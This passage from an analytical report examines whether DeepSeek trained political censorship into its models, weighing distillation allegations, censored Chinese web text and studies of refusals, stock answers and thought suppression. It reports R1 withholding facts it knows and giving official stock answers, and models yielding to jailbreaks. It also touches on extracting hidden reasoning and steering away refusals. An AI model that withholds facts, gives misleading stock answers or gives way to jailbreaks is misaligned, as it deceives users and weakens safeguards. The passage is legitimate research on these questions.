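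| Evasive or official answers that the developer asked the teacher to write | Little or none | The student learns political conformity |

When people talk about distillation from American models, they usually mean one of the first two rows, and neither supplies Chinese official positions. An American model will rarely volunteer, for example, that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. In the last row the teacher does supply these positions, but only because the developer asked for them. In that case, the company would have had a target and used distillation to pursue it.

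### Allegations about R1 and V3

OpenAI said after R1's release that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs in a February 2026 memo to the House China committee. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* notes that OpenAI hasn't explained its accusation in detail. According to Lambert, the original suspicion was that DeepSeek had jailbroken OpenAI's API to get the reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. Such data would belong in the first row of the table.

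DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in the Nature version of its R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Scientific American reports that after peer reviewers commented, the company clarified what kinds of data it had trained on. DeepSeek says in the paper that V3's pretraining text contained answers generated by OpenAI models because other people had put them online, and that it "did not intentionally include" synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* interprets this admission as covering other companies' models as well.

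The denial covers only pretraining, while most distillation happens in post-training. DeepSeek says that much of R1's post-training data came from its own earlier models and human annotators. For one step, though, it says only that "an LLM" rewrote examples in a more conversational style. That LLM was probably V3, but the paper doesn't say so. DeepSeek also reused some of V3's supervised examples for R1, so an outsider would need to know where those came from too.

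Accidental copying from the web would resemble the second row, but with fewer refusals than the teacher gives, since people usually post a chatbot's answers online because they found them useful.

In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA claimed in a joint advisory that DeepSeek used data from American models to help train both R1 and V3, concentrating on reasoning, writing, question answering, agents and specialised work such as law (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). This contradicts DeepSeek's denial, though the two could be consistent if all the copied data went into post-training. DeepSeek has never said that it did.

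Writing and question answering are the subjects most likely to pass on a Western view of China. If the advisory is right, R1's political answers should be more Western than those of a model trained on mathematics alone. But R1 gave template answers about Taiwan, so something else in its training must have produced them.

China's Commerce Ministry called the US accusations baseless and distillation a common practice, according to a translation of its statement in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, since American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. DeepSeek itself did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

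### Anthropic's two reports

Anthropic has published more detail than OpenAI. In February 2026 it attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. It says it matched IP addresses and payment methods, saw accounts send identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, and used request metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers.

Anthropic describes three kinds of task. In the first, DeepSeek's accounts sought reasoning on varied subjects, sometimes by showing Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the thinking that might have led there. In the second, they asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which could supply the scores for reinforcement learning. A student model trained on those scores learns which answers Claude rated highly under DeepSeek's criteria, so the rubrics, which Anthropic doesn't describe, would matter as much as Claude's own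 standards. The third kind concerned censored political topics.

Lambert predicted that the operation would have a negligible effect on V4 because he considered 150,000 samples barely a substantial experiment. He guessed that a small team had run it without much of the company knowing. He also thought it very unlikely that DeepSeek had used Claude for live reinforcement learning, because the requests were spread across so many accounts.

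R1's supervised training set held 804,745 examples, so 150,000 would be nearly a fifth of it. However, DeepSeek may have discarded much of what it collected, and V4's set was probably larger.

Anthropic's second report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), makes the small scale a much weaker objection. It was published on 10 September 2026 and covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the report's figure for DeepSeek as more than 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July, about 80 times the February total. Lambert had estimated that each exchange by two other Chinese labs used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that rate, DeepSeek's July traffic would total 120 to 300 billion tokens, roughly the range he said could meaningfully improve post-training.

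The July data came from DeepSeek's own customers. According to Infobae, DeepSeek looked for particular strings of text to identify requests sent through outside tools such as Claude Code, a programming assistant, and forwarded those requests to Anthropic's Opus model. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that DeepSeek didn't tell the customers. Requests from programming tools are mostly about code, so a student model trained on the replies would learn few refusals and little about Chinese politics.

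Anthropic says Moonshot, which used a similar forwarding method, showed its customers Claude's replies as if they came from its own Kimi models. If DeepSeek did the same, anyone who evaluated its model through such a tool that month may have tested Claude instead. The safety and political tests discussed so far used plain prompts or downloaded weights, so forwarding probably didn't affect them.

Neither of Anthropic's reports explains R1's behavior in January 2025, because the July traffic came a year and a half later and Anthropic gives no dates for the earlier exchanges with DeepSeek. The case for deliberate distillation in R1 and V3 rests on OpenAI's allegations and the agencies' advisory.

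### The requests about censored topics

Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, such as those about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. This is unusually direct evidence for an outsider, because it concerns what DeepSeek's staff asked for rather than how a finished model behaved.

| | What Anthropic's account contains |
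|---|---|
| Observed | Requests for such alternatives, from accounts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek researchers |
| Inferred | The researchers "likely" wanted to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored topics |
| Undisclosed | How many requests there were and when, what they looked like, what Claude wrote, and whether any of it reached a model |

The only sample prompt in Anthropic's post is about data analysis. The phrase "alternatives to queries" could mean either evasive answers or rewritten questions. Evasive answers would be directly usable as training examples, while rewritten questions would have other uses, such as filling the official bank of political questions that a Chinese chatbot must not refuse, or training a filter to tell forbidden questions from permitted ones.

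All of those uses are work on political conformity, so the requests would be evidence of a deliberate effort even if Anthropic guessed the wrong purpose. A researcher might also have been studying how Claude handles censorship, with no plan to train anything. That explanation would fit a handful of requests fairly well but not thousands, so the missing count matters a lot.

Lambert's point about scale is weaker here than it is against claims about capability. He dismissed this item as minor work on sensitive queries, which is fair as a judgment of how much Claude improved V4. But Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 examples to make a small model censor questions about Taiwan. If 1% of the 150,000 exchanges concerned censored topics, DeepSeek would have collected 1,500 examples.

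His guess about a small team doesn't settle the question of intent either, because at a company with a few hundred staff, one small team probably handles political compliance. Intent depends on whether somebody with authority let the results into a training run, and the evidence doesn't show whether anyone did. V3 could already write patriotic statements, so a team that used Claude may have wanted smoother evasions than R1's templates.

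Anthropic has an interest in this account because Claude competes with DeepSeek's models and the company has long supported American controls on exports of advanced chips to China. In its post, Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for those controls and warns that authoritarian governments could use copied models for surveillance and disinformation. The requests about dissidents fit that argument well, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the logs.

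Anthropic's account is more credible because it reported no similar requests from Moonshot or MiniMax, two other Chinese developers, although it attributed over 20 times as many exchanges to Moonshot as to DeepSeek and over 80 times as many to MiniMax. If Anthropic had added the political accusation for effect, it could easily have made it against all three.

None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February allegations. The Commerce Ministry's later statement answered the American advisory, not these allegations. DeepSeek could easily have denied the claim, but a denial might have drawn attention to a subject that Chinese companies avoid, so its silence is weak evidence of whether the claim is true.

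### DeepSeek's six distilled models

DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six small models and released them alongside it, so outsiders can test them. These models censored almost none of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. Naseh and colleagues counted as censorship both template answers and cases where a model produced some reasoning and then refused or gave a template reply.

| Student | Starting model | Template answers or refusals without reasoning | Refusals or templates after some reasoning | Total |
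|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.29% |
| 14B | Qwen2.5 | 0.01% | 0.28% | 0.29% |
| 32B | Qwen2.5 | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.30% |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 70B | Llama 3.3, already trained as an assistant | 0.00% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

The totals come to between 15 and 30 prompts per model. Yet DeepSeek trained the students on the same set of about 800,000 supervised examples that it used for R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* shows that these examples predate R1, although people often describe them as its outputs. The reasoning examples came from a version of the model that had completed only its first round of reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers software could check. Many of the others came from the set DeepSeek had built for V3.

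R1 differs from its students in two main ways. It started from V3's base model instead of Qwen or Llama, and after the supervised examples it went through a second round of reinforcement learning that the students didn't have. The students don't give the template answers, so the supervised examples can't be their only source. The answers must come mainly from V3's pretraining, the second round of reinforcement learning, or both.

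The shared set probably held few template answers on Taiwan. In the Taiwan experiment, a training set with about 1% template answers was enough to make a small model censor most questions on the subject. In the shared set, 1% would be about 8,000 examples. If the effect depends on the number of such answers rather than their share, the set may have held almost none.

The set does seem to have contained a few refusals. In one case, a user asked how questions about Tiananmen Square were affecting "virtual citizen credits". Where its reasoning should have been, the student wrote a paragraph introducing itself as DeepSeek-R1. It then refused in exactly the words R1 uses to refuse a question about Tiananmen. A model built on Qwen or Llama is very unlikely to have arrived at that wording independently. Naseh and colleagues also think some censored examples may have got into the data.

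Most of the students' censored replies concerned Tiananmen, as did most of V3's outright refusals of the same prompts. Both models' training included V3's supervised examples, which would explain the overlap.

R1's second round of reinforcement learning is the more likely source of the template answers. V3 shares R1's base model but answered about 87% of these prompts without a template, so the base model didn't make templates inevitable. DeepSeek also used its safety reward model in the second round. If the templates came from that round, DeepSeek introduced most of R1's visible political conformity late in training and over a short stretch, with at most 12,000 questions on harmlessness. That would fit a deliberate decision better than official answers scattered by accident through the data. Testing the version of R1 from just before the second round would settle whether the templates came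 from it, but only DeepSeek is known to have that version.

### What the students' origins can hide

A distilled student keeps some of the political slant of its base model, because the 800,000 training examples taught it little about China. Meta had post-trained Llama 3.3, and the student built on it gave the fewest censored replies. Alibaba works under the same rules as DeepSeek, so the students built on its Qwen models could have inherited a milder slant that a count of template answers would miss.

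The Communist Party feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in a later distilled model probably came from the Alibaba model it was built on. The low rates for the six models therefore show only that DeepSeek's data didn't teach the students template answers, not that they discuss Chinese politics as an American model would.

### Which half distillation could explain

Distillation from American models doesn't explain political conformity, and the limited evidence suggests it would have the opposite effect. When Naseh and colleagues forced R1 to reason before answering, its replies matched those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high better than the replies of R1 1776, Perplexity's uncensored version, in about 70% of comparisons. This would be expected if R1 had learned from text written by OpenAI's models, though it could also have learned the same facts from ordinary web pages.

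The distillation explanation fits weak misuse refusal better, since a student trained on a rival's mathematics and code would gain skill without learning to refuse. The small distilled models behaved this way, giving safe answers only 54% of the time on average before Wang and colleagues retrained them. But reasoning examples from DeepSeek's own R1-Zero would leave out refusals just as OpenAI's would, so showing that DeepSeek copied a rival would add little to the explanation based on reasoning training.

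A developer can also add refusals after distilling. The American agencies say that Z.ai had copied billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, yet CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better than V4 did. That comparison isn't conclusive, because some of the copying may have come too late to affect GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's own record is clearer, since V4 Pro came out two months after Anthropic's first report and refused every plain harmful request that FAR.AI sent it. Whatever DeepSeek had copied by then didn't stop it from teaching the model to refuse.

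## Testing the training-data explanation: censored Chinese text or deliberate training

Chinese official answers are unlikely to have come from American models, but they are common on Chinese websites. The training-data explanation is that DeepSeek collected a great deal of Chinese web text, which censors had already filtered and state media had filled with government statements, and its models learned the official answers from it. On this account, nobody at the company decided what the models should say about Taiwan.

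The idea that censored text can shape a model's output predates today's chatbots. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared programs trained on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship, with programs trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Developers commonly used both encyclopedias to train Chinese-language software. The programs labelled news headlines as positive or negative. When a headline described the commander of China's garrison in Hong Kong taking a tough stance on stability, the program trained on Baidu Baike labelled it positive, while human readers and the program trained on Wikipedia labelled it negative.

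### How much state media gets into the data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much Chinese state writing reaches the collections that developers train on. They gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

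The share is much higher among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, where 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer that excluded those sites would still keep about 88% of the documents with copied text.

Smaller languages can be more exposed to state-controlled media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that in FineWeb, another large web collection, articles from state-controlled outlets make up as much as 17.8% of the data in Uyghur, a language of China's Xinjiang region.

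DeepSeek hasn't published the text it used to train V3, so outsiders can't count the state articles in it. But any large sample of Chinese web pages would almost certainly include many of the same documents.

### From state text to favourable answers

To test how such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining copies of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on scripted news, on other state-controlled news with similar subjects and dates, or on a random sample of Chinese web pages. They then asked each copy 144 questions about China and compared its answers with the original model's. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction.

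When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said no and called China a democratic country. The original model and the copy trained on general web pages both said yes.

Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text before the experiment, which probably made it easy to shift. V3 had seen far more, so 6,400 articles would shift it less, but its pretraining data could also contain far more such articles.

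Commercial models show signs of the same influence. Waight and colleagues took 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave the first ten words to GPT and Claude models, which completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They also asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which language each answer came from, judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of comparisons. On questions that weren't about China, they chose that answer about half the time, as expected by chance.

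OpenAI doesn't answer to Chinese regulators and had no evident wish to please Beijing. A model's answers in Chinese can therefore favor the Chinese government without its developer intending it.

### What censored text should and shouldn't produce

These experiments suggest how DeepSeek's models should behave if censored text were the only cause. The alternative is that DeepSeek also trained them for political conformity in post-training.

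| | Censored text is the only cause | DeepSeek also trained for conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the question | Strong in Chinese, weak in languages that have little in common with it | Strong in any language that the training reached |
| Base model, before post-training | Already gives official answers | Gives them less often |
| Form of the answer | Slanted or incomplete | Refusals and stock answers too |
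| Knowledge of censored events | Missing or patchy | Present but withheld |

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* distinguishes hard censorship (refusals, error messages and canned denials) from soft censorship (leaving out or playing down key facts). In its tests on political figures, a model usually showed only one kind. Training on censored text should mainly produce soft censorship, because a news article that omits a protest doesn't contain a refusal to discuss it.

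### Refusals in nine models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model all the questions in Chinese, in random order, in 100 separate conversations, for a total of 14,500 prompts per model. They also asked every model except Baidu's Ernie Bot the same questions in English.

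Pan and Xu identified refusals by looking for stock phrases in short answers, with a cut-off of 100 characters. The table shows the share of Chinese-language questions that each model refused.

| Model | Country | Year of test | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | United States | 2023 | 2.8% |
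| Llama 2 and GPT-4 | United States | 2023 | Between 0% and 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 2023 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 2025 | 0% |

Asking each question a hundred times makes the figure for that question precise, but there are only 145 questions. If they were a random sample of sensitive questions, DeepSeek's true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 44%, so its difference from Ernie Bot may be due to chance.

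Censored training text doesn't explain the gap between Chinese and American models well, because the gap is far too large. GPT-4o completed phrases from Chinese state media in Waight and colleagues' test but refused none of Pan and Xu's questions, so state media in its training data evidently didn't teach it to refuse. The Chinese models also differ widely from one another. BaiChuan refused six times as often as ChatGLM in the same year, although both developers could draw on the same Chinese web.

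Pan and Xu point out that the version of ChatGLM they tested came out before China's 2023 measures took effect, which fits the legal explanation. They add that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low rate.

The 36% refusal rate probably understates DeepSeek's political conformity, because a patriotic statement of more than 100 characters doesn't count as a refusal. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, more than any other model, while the American models did so 6% to 10% of the time. Pan and Xu used DeepSeek through an API, where a filter could have contributed to the refusals, but they almost always got some response.

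Some inaccurate answers seem to result from missing data. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. A model might make this error if his name rarely appeared in its training data, and a developer trying to please officials would be unlikely to choose such an answer.

### How Pan and Xu separate data from intervention

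If censored Chinese text caused the refusals, the models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found that the models did, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. They conclude that training data contributes to the gap between Chinese and American models but can't explain all of it.

This comparison is less decisive because training on Chinese text can also affect a model's answers in English. When Waight and colleagues gave Llama extra pretraining on Chinese news, its English answers changed. A small gap between languages is therefore compatible with some influence from censored text.

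Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics, on which the government allows public discussion or publicises its own view. The Chinese models refused far less often on these, which is evidence against general technical weakness as the cause but weaker evidence against censored training data. Pan and Xu checked that information on each topic was available on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, so Chinese text on them is plentiful, and a model with gaps in its data would also do better on them.

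The researchers think Chinese companies intentionally restrict political answers to comply with the government. They caution that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals, and they don't rule out that training data played a part.

### The same questions in Korean and Farsi

Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o translate their 10,030 prompts into three other languages and put them to R1.

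| Language | Censored answers | Outright refusals, as a share of censored answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 2.70% |
| Chinese | 99.57% | 0.02% |
| Korean | 81.34% | 0.00% |
| Farsi | 61.16% | 0.08% |

The researchers selected prompts that had drawn censored answers in English, so the table can't show whether R1 censors more in English than in Chinese. Some of the drop in censorship in the other languages is likely to be chance, since R1 might answer a borderline prompt properly if asked again in English.

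The ranking of the three translated languages fits both explanations. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, the influence of Chinese news spread most to languages whose writing systems overlap with simplified Chinese, including Korean. Naseh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have emphasised some languages more than others when it trained R1's behaviour.

The rate in Farsi is more informative than the ranking. Chinese censors don't edit Farsi websites, and Farsi and Chinese use different scripts, yet R1 gave a stock answer to about 6,100 of the Farsi prompts (61%). What R1 learned from censored Chinese text might bias a few Farsi answers, but it is hard to see how it could replace most of them with patriotic statements.

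R1 also refused outright about 270 times in English but only about twice in Chinese, where it almost always gave the official position instead. A limit on refusals, like the one in the Chinese standard, would encourage such answers.

### Official talking points by language

In CAISI's evaluation, by contrast, R1 repeated official talking points about ten times as often in Chinese as in English, which is the pattern that training on censored Chinese text would produce.

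R1 may therefore conform politically in two ways. It gives stock answers, which Naseh and colleagues found in every language they tried, and its answers remain slanted when it reasons through a question, though almost entirely in Chinese. This reading assumes that CAISI's set-up bypassed the stock answers by making R1 reason first, which nobody has confirmed.

The data explanation fits R1-0528 less well, because its English score rose so much that its Chinese score was only 1.6 times its English score. If DeepSeek built R1-0528 from the same pretrained model as R1, as one would expect of an update, the web text was the same for both, so it can't explain the rise.

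Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking showed a much wider gap between languages than DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Kimi was as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese but far less censored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Both companies had access to the same Chinese web, so R1-0528's high censorship score in English in the earlier test probably reflects something that DeepSeek did and Moonshot didn't, though CAISI used a larger set of questions for Kimi.

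### Missing knowledge and withheld knowledge

Decades of censorship have removed much of the Chinese-language discussion of protests and dissidents, so a model trained only on what remains would learn little about them. R1's answers contained a good deal of information about them when Naseh and colleagues made it reason first. That information could have come from English web pages.

Qiu and colleagues found something similar within single answers. On the 99 topics that Chinese censors had deleted most often, R1's reasoning nearly always contained more of the key terms than its final answer did. This is partly because a reasoning model repeats the question before it answers. But the missing terms must at least have been available to the model, so a gap in the training data can't explain why the final answer omitted them.

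Pan and Xu describe a refusal that is even harder to explain by missing training text. DeepSeek declined their request for travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Chinese websites have plenty of advice for visitors to the Great Wall, so overly broad filtering or refusal training would explain this better, though it is only one example.

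### Thought suppression

The form of R1's stock answers is the best evidence that post-training shaped them. R1 normally puts its reasoning between two markers, but in a stock answer it writes the markers with nothing between them. Ordinary web pages don't contain this format. R1 learned it in post-training, so it must also have learned there when to leave out the reasoning.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) call this behaviour thought suppression. They built a program that makes a model list topics it shouldn't discuss, then checks each topic by sending the model ordinary requests about it. When they ran the program on DeepSeek's largest distilled model, which has 70 billion parameters, the model refused requests on topics such as Taiwan, Tibet, human rights and protests.

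DeepSeek built that model on Meta's Llama 3.3, which answered requests on all of those topics. Meta chose Llama's pretraining text, and DeepSeek added only its own supervised examples. The refusals must therefore have come from those examples, and censored web text could have affected the refusals only indirectly.

Rager and colleagues also measured how closely thought suppression and refusal go together, using 300 answers balanced between refusals and non-refusals:

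- Thought suppression appeared in 96% of refusals.
- Only 60% of the answers with thought suppression were refusals. The rest included brief answers to harmless questions and longer answers that followed official Chinese positions.
- When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three, one of them about types of tea. But its internal preference for opening with "Sorry" over "Okay" shifted towards refusal.

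Skipping the reasoning therefore doesn't cause a refusal by itself. The brief answers also suggest that the habit could have begun innocently. If many of DeepSeek's training examples for everyday questions had no reasoning, the model could have learned to skip it on anything that didn't look like a problem to solve. The official content could then have come from another part of training. But Naseh and colleagues found that R1 usually began by reasoning on non-sensitive questions, so this explanation doesn't account for why it skipped reasoning so consistently on questions about Chinese politics.

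These results conflict with Naseh and colleagues' finding that the same 70-billion-parameter model censored its answers to only 0.15% of their prompts. The two teams may have started the model's replies differently, which would matter a lot because the censored replies skip the usual start. The results may also differ because Rager and colleagues' program searches for the topics a model is most likely to refuse. If Rager and colleagues' result is more representative, DeepSeek's supervised examples contained more political answers than Naseh and colleagues' count suggests, and it is less certain that the stock answers came from R1's last round of reinforcement learning. Supervised training and reinforcement learning are both stages of post-training, so the web isn't the main source of the refusals either way.

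Rager and colleagues say their method can't distinguish refusals that a developer trained deliberately from refusals that the model generalised from other examples without anyone intending it. Only the training data could show which happened.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for the behaviour in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) compared activations on prompts that models refused with those on prompts they answered, and used the average difference as a direction. Shifting a model's activations along this direction made it refuse more or less. In Llama 3.1 8B, this could lower the probability of refusing one set of harmful requests from 92% to 11%.

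In models distilled from R1, researchers found another direction, which controlled thought suppression. Steering the models against it restored their reasoning and removed the censorship. Adjusting a single direction would not have produced facts the models lacked, so the result again points to a learned habit of withholding, though it doesn't show who intended it.

Refusals can also persist after an attempt to remove them. Rager and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's R1 1776 and found that, at full precision, it refused none of ten groups of politically sensitive topics. When they stored its weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, it refused all ten. Perplexity's own service had been running the compressed version, and the company fixed the problem by April 2025.

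Jiralerspong and Bricken found a different kind of internal evidence in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One of its features responded to any mention of Taiwan, including its companies and culture. When they strengthened this feature and asked the model what was on its mind, it replied that it represented the Chinese government. The model could easily have learned such a close link between Taiwan and speaking for the government from state media, but Alibaba's post-training could also have created it.

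### Testing the base model

A base model has not yet had post-training, so its behavior reflects only what it learned from web text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai came close to testing a base model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). They trained a related reference model to copy a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then measured where the two still differed across 518 groups of test prompts. A large remaining difference on one subject suggests that the suspect model treats that subject specially.

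For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the group of prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics scored 4.3 to 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, depending on the measure. Llama 2 showed no such difference between its base and post-trained versions, so the researchers attribute Qwen's difference to post-training. For an older DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the difference was only 0.9 to 1.8 standard deviations. A group needs about 1.6 to be in the top 5%.

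The weak signal for DeepSeek is hard to interpret. The company may have done little political post-training on that early model. But the method detects only differences from the reference model, so if the reference model already gave official answers because of the web text it was trained on, a post-trained model that gave the same answers wouldn't stand out. Haselhorst and colleagues also say that comparing a base model with its post-trained version can't establish intent, and they tested no reasoning models and no model near R1's size.

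DeepSeek has published both V3-Base and R1-Zero, so the explanation can be tested directly, but no published study seems to have examined either model's political answers. A base model continues a text instead of answering questions, so a tester would give it the opening of an encyclopedia entry on the 1989 protests, for example, in several languages and compare the continuations. If the official answers come from the web, V3-Base and R1-Zero should already give them. V3's low rate of stock answers suggests that these two models would give few stock answers, though V3's post-training may have raised or lowered that rate.

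### When choosing data is a decision

Censored text and deliberate training are not entirely separate explanations, because developers choose their training text. In 2025, during a campaign by China's internet regulator, BaiChuan "stopped using questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages, according to the regulator's report, which Pan and Xu quote. Pan and Xu had tested BaiChuan two years before the campaign, so it can't explain the model's 60% refusal rate. But it shows the state influencing a model through the developer's choice of text.

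Filtering training data can raise the share of state media without adding any articles. Suppose state media supplies 24% of the documents on a political subject, and the developer removes a third of the rest because they criticise the government. State media's share of the remaining documents is then 24 ÷ (24 + 50.7), or about 32%. The model would learn a stronger official slant even though nobody had written official answers for it to copy.

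Whether such a filter makes official answers part of the operative target depends on its purpose. A company that discards criticism of the Communist Party so that its model will pass a security assessment is aiming at political conformity as much as one that writes the official answers itself, but a company whose spam filter rejects the same pages is not. The two companies' models might be identical, so an outsider would need the filter's rules to tell which company was which. DeepSeek says it filters its pretraining data but hasn't published the rules.

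A model can also become slanted because its developer trained it on text that was freely available. Waight and colleagues note that state outlets often don't charge for their articles, while many other publishers restrict access. This has probably affected American companies' models too. In Waight and colleagues' comparisons on China's leaders and institutions, the Chinese answer was more favourable than the English one 84.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Few people would conclude that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted to promote the Chinese government, so a similar slant in DeepSeek's Chinese answers would be little evidence that DeepSeek wanted to.

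## Combining the evidence: a worked calculation

None of the five explanations accounts for everything testers have found in DeepSeek's models. Asking whether DeepSeek intended its models' behaviour would force one answer onto two behaviours that may have different causes, so it is better to ask two questions:

- Did DeepSeek deliberately train political conformity into its models?
- Did DeepSeek knowingly accept weak misuse refusals?

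### Five explanations against seven findings

The first five findings below concern politics and the last two concern misuse.

- **Template answers:** R1 gave stock answers about Chinese politics with nothing between its reasoning markers.
- **Other languages:** R1 also gave stock answers to 61% of the same prompts in Farsi.
- **Withheld facts:** R1 answered in full once researchers made it reason first.
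- **Chinese slant:** in CAISI's test, R1 repeated official talking points about ten times as often in Chinese as in English.
- **Claude requests:** Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to political queries.
- **Jailbreaks:** R1's weights and V4 Pro both gave way to most jailbreak attempts.
- **Plain refusals:** V4 Pro refused every plain harmful request that FAR.AI sent it.

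In the table, "predicted" means the explanation makes the finding more likely, "against" means it makes the finding less likely, and "neutral" means it makes little difference.

| Explanation | Template answers | Other languages | Withheld facts | Chinese slant | Claude requests | Jailbreaks | Plain refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese regulation | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Neutral | Predicted | Predicted | Against |
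| Limited safety resources | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Predicted | Predicted |
| Commitment to open source | Against | Against | Against | Neutral | Neutral | Predicted | Neutral |
| Distillation from Western models | Against | Against | Predicted | Neutral | Neutral | Predicted | Against |
| Censored Chinese text | Against | Against | Against | Predicted | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

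Some of these marks are debatable. For example, plain refusals are neutral for open source because FAR.AI tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's API, where a filter could have contributed to the refusals, so a developer that leaves safeguards out of its weights might still get that result.

The marks in a row don't show how strong each finding is, so counting them would be a mistake. Four of the five explanations predict the jailbreak results, so those results do little to separate those four. The template answers are more useful because only regulation predicts them.

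### Was political conformity trained in deliberately?

Somebody must have built the filter on DeepSeek's hosted service, so it doesn't need a calculation. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that R1, V3.1 and V3.2, run on DeepSeek's own service, all refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Three models are unlikely to have learned to refuse the same five questions about a company's finances, so a filter probably reacted to the speech.

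The calculation therefore concerns the weights. "Deliberate" means that somebody with authority over training chose data, examples or rewards so that the model would give official answers or avoid the subject. This includes cases where censored text also contributed. "Accidental" means that nobody made such a choice.

The prior is 2 to 1 in favour of deliberate training, though this and every other number in the calculation is illustrative. It is above even because Chinese rules require tests of a model's unfiltered output on political questions, which gives a developer a strong reason not to leave the answers to chance. It is no higher because developers under those rules produce quite different models. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Chinese and other models hundreds of sensitive questions and found that some of the Chinese ones criticised the government. One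 question to GLM-5.3 Flash, made by Z.ai, was whether China violates human rights. Its answer was yes, and it described extensive documentation. Since the prior already includes the rules, they can't count again as a finding.

| Finding | Probability if deliberate | Probability if accidental | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template answers | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Other languages | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Withheld facts | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
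| Chinese slant | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Claude requests | 0.21 | 0.04 | About 5 |

Each ratio assumes that the findings above it are already known. The reasons for them are:

- **Template answers:** post-training must have shaped the empty reasoning markers, but the habit could have begun innocently, with everyday questions that needed no reasoning.
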